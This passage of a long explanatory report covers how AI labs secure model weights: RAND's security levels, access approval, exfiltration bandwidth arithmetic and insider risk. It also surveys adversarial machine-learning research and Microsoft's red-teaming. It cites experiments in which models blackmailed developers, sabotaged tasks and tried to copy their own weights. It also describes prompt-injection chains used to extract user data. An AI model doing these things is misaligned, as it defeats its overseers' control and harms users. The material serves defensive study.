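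| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, processors that protect weights in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

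RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it stops. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them. Better software doesn't stop a bribed technician, for example, so the company can't make up for the gap by spending more on other defences.

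The assurances get weaker at higher levels. A Level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while a Level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND judged that Level 5 was not yet possible and that some of the missing measures might take five years to develop.

These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Some thought the Level 3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because, according to the national security experts, most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable checklist, but the upper two are closer to an informed guess.

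### Where the labs stand

Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all drawn on RAND's work in their safety policies. When Thiergart gave her talk in May 2025, labs had not said publicly which level they had reached. She estimated that most of the leading ones were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3, with a few starting on parts of Level 4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts them at roughly Level 3, which is also an estimate rather than the result of an audit.

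The post also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorized users gained entry to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor. Unauthorized access to a model is less serious than copying its weights. But RAND lists suppliers with access as an attack route, and a lab has less direct control over them than over its own staff.

Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). They assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design moves model development onto a network with no outside connection and keeps the weights in more restricted enclaves within it.

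The Task Force wants labs to be able to start working like this within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't ask them to do so yet. A lab can switch that quickly only if it ordered suitable buildings and chips years earlier, so the draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to obtain. Security chiefs and engineers from several labs contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

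### Who can touch the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system for controlling access to model weights. A researcher who needs direct access for an experiment logs in with a physical security key and writes down why she needs access. If a second person approves the request, she gets temporary access that expires automatically.

Writing access management software is probably easier than finding every other way to reach the weights, which engineers also have to do. They might find an automated account that nobody has used since last year, permissions that an engineer kept after changing teams, or a copy that somebody made during an outage. The first item on Anthropic's 2025 list of remaining security work was reducing exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. Access management requires detailed knowledge of how the company's systems fit together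 and the patience to keep checking them.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. As a rough illustration, if 50 people have access and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a thief, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If two people must approve every request, the thief needs at least two recruits, and the chance falls to about 9%. With 15 people and two-person approval, it is about 1%.

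The calculation assumes that an honest approver refuses a dishonest request. If approvers stop reading the requests, as the call-centre staff did in the broadband example, requiring a second person adds very little protection. Designing approvals that people still take seriously after a year requires some psychology as well as programming.

Most researchers need to use the weights, for example to run or fine-tune the model, but don't need a copy. Engineers can therefore avoid part of the dispute over numbers by building narrow software interfaces that allow those operations but don't release the weights. RAND recommends such interfaces from Level 3 upward. They have to be small enough for someone to check thoroughly, because any bug could let the weights leak.

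An attacker may also take over an honest employee's laptop or insert malicious code into the software that handles the weights. Anthropic uses ordinary software engineering to defend against these attacks. It allows only approved programs to run on staff devices and requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures on changes to sensitive code.

### How fast the weights can leave

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. The time needed to copy them over a network is

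time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief can copy it in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but needs about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. If the security team notices the slower transfer within a week, the thief has less than 4% of the model.

A limit on outgoing data therefore delays theft, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, much longer than the 185 days needed to steal the weights. The thief can also cut that time to 46 days by reducing each parameter to four bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

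Legitimate traffic is the harder problem. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular product. A service that sent its users 10 million tokens a second would need 320 megabits a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic could copy the whole model in 58 days.

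This probably explains some of the heated disagreement RAND found among its experts. Some called limits on outgoing data incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Both can be right, depending on whether the system serves a hundred researchers or a hundred million customers.

In 2025, Anthropic described its limits on data flow as preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to steal the weights before being caught. The work had already helped the company, because engineers have to learn where all the data goes before they can cap its flow. Setting these limits requires network engineers who can distinguish routine transfers, such as backups, from theft.

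Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data transfer for each enclave, which would hold even if an attacker took over the software. Larger amounts of data would have to be carried on encrypted drives. They concede that this might rule out training a single model across several sites, which requires constant data exchange, and list the problem among their open questions.

No such limit protects a lab's training methods. As Thiergart points out, an important discovery may come to a couple of lines of code.

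### Chips, buildings and alarms

Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

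It still falls short of what Level 5 needs, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attack. More subtly, an attacker can combine several permitted operations that together leak the weights. Fixing these weaknesses takes cryptographers and chip designers. A lab also has to approach its suppliers years ahead, while they can still change the design.

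Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank the most important work in AI security. The group ranked two jobs for governments and institutions above any engineering work. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, and better sharing of information about incidents came second. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. These rankings should be read with some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs and built the misconfigured test environments behind Anthropic's July incidents. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

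Network limits also don't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, which can easily hold 2 terabytes. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. At Level 4, a lab bans personal devices near the weights and logs everyone who comes in. The Task Force's draft adds entrances that let through one person at a time and shielding against the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Few software companies employ people who know how to build such rooms, but governments do. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

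Someone has to notice when these protections fail and act on it. Security staff collect logs, write rules that flag odd behaviour, and plant decoys that no honest employee would have a reason to open. Data centres for AI make this job harder. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not handle the volume of data, and that shutting machines down to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. The analyst on duty therefore needs the authority to stop a costly training run, as well as the skill to read the logs.

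### Anthropic's Level 3 and the spring of 2026

Anthropic numbers its protections on its own scale, and it activated AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security measures included more than 100 new controls, among them the two-person approval and the data limits. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security, and it counted 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles.

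The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level wouldn't add much to what such attackers can already do. That is plausible for weapons knowledge, but a state might want the weights for other reasons, such as catching up in AI.

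The standard also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. The name is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. Sophisticated insiders have access to the systems that process weights, or can request it for a limited time, while basic insiders have no access to those systems. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights, although two-person approval does make it harder for them. RAND's Level 3 explicitly covers disgruntled employees, so the two levels aren't equivalent even though they share a number.

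A year later, in early April 2026, Anthropic put its security team in charge of a more ambitious, company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was running so many AI agents internally that the usual access controls were no longer enough.

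Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before exchanging data. The roughly 150 reassigned product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Researchers took turns pausing their work on training models, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

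According to Anthropic's post, the reassignment happened during the spring push, which fits the early-summer finish. Some press reports date it after the July incidents, as if it had been a response to them.

Most of those 150 people had presumably not trained as security specialists, yet they could retire old configurations and tighten permissions once someone had told them what to look for. A lab seems to need a fairly small group of experts who can work out what an attacker would do, and many more competent engineers who can act on their advice. Chaver estimates that only about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against extreme risks, and considers mid-career engineers from labs, large cloud companies and national security agencies especially scarce.

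### Insiders

Technical controls limit what a dishonest employee can do. Personnel security, an older practice that draws on psychology and management, aims to reduce the number of dishonest employees. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) divide the defences into checks before an organization trusts someone, measures that continue afterwards, and foundations such as good management, clear responsibility and a culture in which people report problems.

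Most known malicious insiders developed their harmful intentions after they were hired, so a background check during hiring could not have detected those intentions. A manager who notices that someone has become bitter, and a colleague who knows whom to tell, may help more than a stricter interview. Addressing the grievance early may also prevent the theft, which an access log can't do.

The evidence for particular methods is thin. Martin and Mercer call their own discipline immature compared with cyber security and describe what is known about insider risk as flimsy. Traits such as narcissism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but the link is far too weak to identify thieves. Organizations also tend to underestimate how many insiders they have, because successful ones stay hidden.

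Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of employee vetting and monitoring for labs, with interviews of employees and their references at the upper tiers. They doubt a private company can do enough on its own. US government clearance might help, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for the industry, and a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens.

Labs also give AI systems authorized access, and Martin and Mercer ask how much of personnel security carries over to them. Measures that continue after hiring carry over best. An organization can monitor an AI agent, restrict its access, limit what data it sends out and investigate odd behaviour, much as it would with a person. Pre-employment checks need substitutes, such as test results in place of references and an examination of the training data in place of a work history. Testers can also put a model through far more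 situations in a day than a job applicant would tolerate.

Much of the psychology doesn't carry over to models. A model has no debts, no family and no career to lose, so the usual warning signs and most of what deters people are missing. Martin and Mercer suggest instead deterring the outsiders who might manipulate it. They also argued in early 2025 that a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owners planned to retire it. That may be too confident. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which models blackmailed their developers or users, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. The tests were artificial, so they show what models can do but give little evidence of how often they would do it at work.

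Pistillo and colleagues focus mainly on the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so existing programmes may not cover these models. They recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and further controls for whatever gets past both.

Martin and Mercer go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. Two employees are unlikely to turn dishonest for the same reason on the same day, but two copies of a model share every flaw. If one copy requests access and another approves it, the two-person rule protects much less than it seems to, and the 1% risks in the earlier calculation are not independent. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which should help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may share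 weaknesses too.

A misaligned model could also steal itself by copying its own weights. Many of the defences against spies would help here too. A data limit, for example, works the same way whoever is copying. Thiergart and colleagues have left measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions of their standard. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

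### The cost to research

The main argument against these measures is that they slow research down. AI researchers share code and results freely, try things on short notice and use tools from all over the internet. An isolated network would prevent much of this, and some of the best researchers would probably leave. Thiergart, who strongly supports Level 5, thinks that dividing up information the way intelligence agencies do would reduce labs' productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. If only the careful labs accept these drawbacks, a careless one may overtake them, and the world's most capable model could end up less secure than before.

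Among the security measures for Levels 4 and 5, RAND's experts argued most about those that would hurt productivity and collaboration. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic was sceptical by May 2026, after early discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

One reply is that many of the measures impose little burden. Closing unused accounts slows nobody down, and narrow interfaces let researchers keep working without holding a copy of the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter code reviews hadn't significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped review routine changes, though this is the company's own assessment.

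Theft also takes away a lab's lead. Suppose strict security slows research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would give a rival six months of progress. The measures would then make up for the lost time if they cut the yearly chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. A lab that expects a determined state to try to steal its weights might well accept that tradeoff, but a lab more worried about an honest competitor would not, since security doesn't slow that competitor down. This calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which a lab has little commercial reason to count. That is a good argument for governments to pay part of the cost. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

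If rivals catch up anyway, a lab's weights are less worth stealing. Thiergart responds that sabotage then becomes the greater danger, because two closely matched labs have more reason to damage each other's work, and a lab that loses even a few weeks might never recover.

The objection is strongest against full isolation, where engineers can measure the lost productivity. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running workloads in it to measure how much productivity it would lose. Its roadmap does not include a figure. The prototype largely left out physical controls, so the results would probably understate the full loss.

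## Attacks on machine-learning models in academic research and in company practice

People use the term "AI security" for three different jobs. The first is protecting model weights from theft. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, uses the term this way, and its *AI Security Workstream* concerns the environments where companies train and run their most capable models. The second is using AI to attack or defend computers in general, for example by searching a hospital's software for flaws. The third is securing AI systems themselves, for example so that nobody can trick a bank's chatbot into revealing a customer's balance.

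The meanings of "AI security" are easy to mix up. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by RAND's Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs, is mainly about defending the most capable AI against attackers such as nation states. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee has the same title but is about AI's effects on the country's cybersecurity and infrastructure. People also confuse AI security with AI safety, so Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) set out to distinguish them in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

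The three jobs need different knowledge. Guarding a lab requires knowledge of networks, buildings and staff vetting, while securing a shopping assistant requires understanding why a model might follow an instruction hidden in a customer's review. Protecting the model's weights from theft doesn't prevent that kind of attack. None of the three jobs quite covers the intrusions of 2026, because in those cases AI agents attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to.

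### What researchers attack

Adversarial machine learning is about securing AI systems themselves. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe the six attacks that researchers study most:

- Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model performs badly.
- A backdoor makes a model behave normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.
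- Evasion alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it, as when a spam filter accepts a doctored message.
- Model stealing copies what a model does by collecting its answers, without touching the weights.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Attribute inference reveals a sensitive property of the training data.

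Language models have added prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

Many of these attacks use gradients. If F(ω, x) is the output of a model with weights ω on an input x, the gradient with respect to x measures how strongly a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. An attacker who knows the gradient can directly choose the changes that affect the output most, but computing it normally requires ω. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the weights, and black-box if they can only send inputs (queries) and see the outputs.

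### Two kinds of security work

Security specialists in companies have to deal with the same attacks, but they work under different conditions.

| | Academic research | Company practice |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Usually one model, studied on its own | A product, including the data, accounts, tools and ordinary software around the model |
| Who the attacker is | A set of assumptions about knowledge and access, often generous ones | Mostly scammers, thieves and curious users with little access |
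| What counts as success | A new attack that works, or a defence that survives the attacks tried on it | Less harm and fewer losses, at a cost the business accepts |
| Time available | Typically months on one question | Often only until the release date, then upkeep for as long as the product runs |
| What gets published | Attacks, methods and sometimes code | Selected lessons; many defences stay private |
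| After a flaw is found | The researchers publish it, and someone else may propose a defence | A product team has to fix it, limit the damage or accept the risk |

These are tendencies, and many people do both kinds of work. The last row probably matters most for the skills needed. A researcher can finish a project by showing that a model fails. In a company, someone then has to find out which customers the flaw affects and whether the fix breaks anything else, often while the product is still running.

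Academics have long been criticised for studying models when companies run systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that defences for single models had done little for security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind those defences. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reported that practitioners often describe whole pipelines, sometimes with several models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats the criticism. Several studies have tried to measure the gap between research and practice.

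### What companies knew in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organizations about how they protected their models. The interviewers, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, busy with fraudulent emails and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

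The paper's best-known figure is 25 of 28 organizations lacking the right tools in the introduction, but 22 of 25 in the results, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The second version is more detailed and probably correct, though the two percentages are almost the same. Of the 28 organizations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields, including 10 cybersecurity firms, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

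The analyst's priorities were reasonable. Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. A company with one security specialist and a phishing problem should usually deal with that problem first.

Some of what Siva Kumar and colleagues found is now out of date. They wanted a shared catalogue of attacks on models, like the one security teams already used for ordinary software. Several now exist, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares some of them, including those of the US standards institute NIST, the non-profit MITRE and the software-security foundation OWASP. Chatbots have spread since then, and an attacker can try to manipulate one in plain English without knowing any machine learning. Awareness seems to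 have changed less. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on what individual engineers know about it, which is generally little.

### How much access attackers really have

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to test the academics' assumptions. They asked each person what an outsider could access in one of their projects, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

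Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems. The most common arrangement, according to 32.8% of respondents, was that outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs but had no access to the weights or the training data. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access at all. Only 4.1% of the systems met the conditions for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

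In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Companies, however, tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none, so few fell in the middle range that researchers had mostly studied.

Eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion used attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of survey respondents had a query limit in that range, but these attacks also work on systems with higher limits or none, and 15.6% had no limit. If we add up the survey's categories, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems, one that needs 100 against about 29%, and one that needs only a handful against about 44%. The papers are therefore more relevant than the 4.8% suggests. Reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 wouldn't make it much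 more realistic, but reducing it to well below 100 would.

Attackers can also target a company through a supplier. Almost half of the respondents trained someone else's model further on their own data, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker who puts a backdoor in a popular free model needs no access to the companies that download it. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers in the comparison covered this situation.

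The survey relies on what practitioners believed about their own systems, and attackers may have found routes that the practitioners didn't know about. Its respondents were also mostly in Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so their figures describe the classifiers and prediction systems of 2023 much better than the agents of 2026.

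### Does security training help?

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access. Grosse and colleagues suspect that access depends instead on the business model, the application or the industry, and they conclude that regulation is needed to make these systems safer.

A more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), appears to put more weight on education. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and found that those with a security background worried more about attacks on models. They found no such link for a machine-learning background, and they recommend teaching security within machine-learning courses.

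Twelve people are too few to support this. The p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none exists, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. These values are close, though they fall on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six such tests. A standard correction for that lowers the threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and only work experience in privacy, at 0.001, would pass. In the paper's text, they mistakenly attribute this result to education in privacy.

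The second half of the study is more useful as a trial of teaching material. Fifteen students attempted two capture-the-flag exercises, one of which required them to poison a bakery chatbot's training data. Before the study, nine had learned about attacks on websites through such exercises, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. Kakkad and colleagues had advertised for security enthusiasts, so the exercises may work less well for machine-learning students, the group the researchers most want to reach.

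Harriet Farlow, founder of the AI security company Mileva Security Labs, also puts education first. In *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, Pandagle (2026) reports her view that most AI security failures begin with a lack of literacy rather than a technical problem. Even if she is right, a worried engineer still needs the authority to restrict access to a product that the engineer's company wants as many people as possible to use.

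### Attackers who guess

In July 2022, researchers and company practitioners met at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Practitioners there repeatedly said that real attackers guess, which led some of the participants to write a paper about whether anyone outside a university uses gradients to attack a model.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages that the model could not classify confidently went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined 100 evasive pages in detail and found that their makers had used tricks that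 phishers have known for decades, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. The team looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. If a page had fooled the detector completely, it would have passed with high confidence and no expert would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, answering their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relied on the same lack of evidence when discussing network intrusion detection systems.

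Their explanation is economic. An attacker compares what he expects to gain with what the attack costs him:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

Suppose a crude trick costs $20 and works one time in ten, while a sophisticated attack costs $8,000 in specialist work and works nine times in ten. If success is worth $1,000, one attempt at the crude trick earns $80 on average, while the sophisticated attack loses $7,100. If success is worth $100,000, the expected profits are $9,980 and $82,000. But the attacker can repeat the crude trick, and if the attempts are independent, 22 of them give him about the same 90% chance of success for $440.

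Guessing therefore works better than sophisticated attacks as long as the defender allows repeated attempts. Facebook's spam filter, another of the paper's cases, is designed to prevent them. Its first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, and each layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most effective at the bottom, where few messages arrive. The system combines the layers and delays its response, so spammers can't easily work out what led to their detection.

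Academic papers rarely covered systems like this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured the attacker's working time. Researchers usually measured the attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so an attacker short of time might well have preferred the third-placed team's method.

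The argument from cost is weaker for some of the attackers who matter to AI safety. Phishers attack in bulk and can succeed even if most attempts fail. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon, or a state that wants to sabotage a rival's system, may value a single success highly and have few chances before the defender notices, which is a good reason to prepare carefully. Attackers who have stolen the weights, or downloaded them because the developer published them, can also practise unobserved on their own computers. White-box research is then fairly realistic, even though phishers rarely use gradients.

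### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft has run an AI red team since 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 of the team's operations. They advise testers to start from the harm a product could do and work backwards to how someone might cause it. The same language model needs different tests when it helps a novelist and when it summarizes patient records.

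One of the eight lessons in "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. The paper quotes a security saying, "real hackers don't break in, they log in". In one operation, the testers combined several hand-written prompt injections to learn about a product's internal functions, have the model write a script that used them, and extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the data leaked through the software around the model.

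Another lesson is that red-teaming differs from running safety benchmarks, which cover only known harms. Microsoft's testers wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams, so they connected a model to speech software and showed that it could carry on a whole conversation with a user by itself. Testers have to think of such a crime before anyone can write a benchmark for it, and that takes some knowledge of criminals as well as models.

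Bullwinkel and colleagues support the claim about gradients partly with the same 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese's team studied, so the two papers aren't fully independent. The rest of their evidence is about what worked for Microsoft's testers. A team with so many products to cover will naturally try the easiest attack first and stop when it succeeds. Its results show that many products fail against easy attacks, but not how well they would resist other attacks after Microsoft had blocked the easy ones.

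The red team only finds risks, and product teams develop the fixes. The paper is therefore much more useful for learning how to break AI systems than how to repair them. It also uses "safety" mainly for illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech, so its split between safety and security operations is not a split between AI safety and everything else.

### What stays unpublished

Companies seldom publish even this much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) uses public reports and news stories to examine six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and notes that industry teams don't disclose all their methods.

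Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this secrecy and academic incentives together distort the public record. A researcher can publish an attack after breaking one system once, under conditions she chooses. A defence is harder to publish because she has to show that it holds across many models and against attackers who know about it, without making the product slow or inaccurate, and a later paper may still refute her. Universities are badly placed to do the engineering needed to put a defence into a working product, while companies can do it but have little reason to describe the result. Zhang cites a review of one kind of model theft in which the reviewers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several categories, which could mean that companies had no defences or that they did not disclose them.

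Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on which reviews he included. Counting every citation in his appendix, including duplicates, gives a ratio of 1.4, which falls to 1.1 without the most attack-heavy review and rises to 1.9 without the most defence-heavy one. The right ratio is also not obvious, since one good defence can stop many attacks.

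Security conferences and journals accounted for 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues were nearly balanced, with 332 and 297. Zhang takes this as a sign that security reviewers favour attack papers. They may, but many defences are new training methods, which researchers would naturally send to an AI conference.

His claim about secrecy doesn't depend on the count, and it is more convincing. Someone who knows only the published literature will see many successful attacks and few defences in use, and may conclude that every AI product is poorly defended. That may be wrong about a company that protects its products well and never writes about it. But secrecy also hides bad defences. Before July 2026, outsiders had no good way to know that Anthropic's hacking tests relied largely on a single layer of defence.

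Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can defend them. He replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when several types of attack were already well understood. The second is that researchers have proposed enough defences, but companies fail to use them. Zhang partly accepts this, and the surveys support it. Most of the organizations in the 2020 interviews had nobody who could have used a published defence, so more papers would not have helped. If this objection is right, companies mainly lack engineers who can adapt a defence to a particular product and keep it working. Zhang doesn't propose specific ways to change the incentives.

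### What academic research is good for

Academic attacks are still useful because defenders need someone to test their claims under the worst conditions, and a company's own staff are often in a poor position to do it. Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences accepted by a single conference. Without that work, companies might have adopted and trusted some of the seven.

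Worst-case testing also partly answers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which reports a test of a malware detector in actual use, argues that an attacker could run a similar search by trial and error. The gradient helps the researcher find a weakness sooner, but the weakness exists either way. However, where a defender limits the number of attempts, as Facebook does, trial and error may miss some weaknesses that a gradient exposes.

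Early warning is harder to evaluate because many warnings never come true, but practitioners' worries are not a reliable guide to future threats either. In the 2020 interviews, each organization named the one attack that would hurt it most, and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software libraries, though some may still have worried about these. Three years later, about half of the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues were building on other people's models. A research programme guided by the interview answers would have started work on supply chains late.

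Independence is valuable because a university researcher can usually publish an embarrassing result about a product without asking the company that sells it. However, she rarely sees the whole system or the records of real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues could study the phishing detector only because a company gave them the data, and several of them worked in industry. They want companies to share the designs of their systems and pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They also want researchers to release their code, which accompanied only half of the papers they reviewed. The METR and Redwood investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had both independence and access, though only briefly.

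## Testing whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

AI labs worry that language models will help people without scientific training make a dangerous virus. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards would still have to do weeks of practical laboratory work to make one. Researchers can measure a model's knowledge fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out whether a beginner could use it.

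### What a test score leaves out

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote it, gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. The latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Biology novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28%. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models, but the novices apparently left much of the models' ability unused.

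In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But models alone often did better than novices using them.

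These effects are large, but they come from tests that used questions on a screen. A novice in a laboratory has to form her own questions, which means noticing that her cells look unhealthy and describing the problem. She also has to recognize a wrong answer before she wastes a week on it.

### A trial with 153 novices

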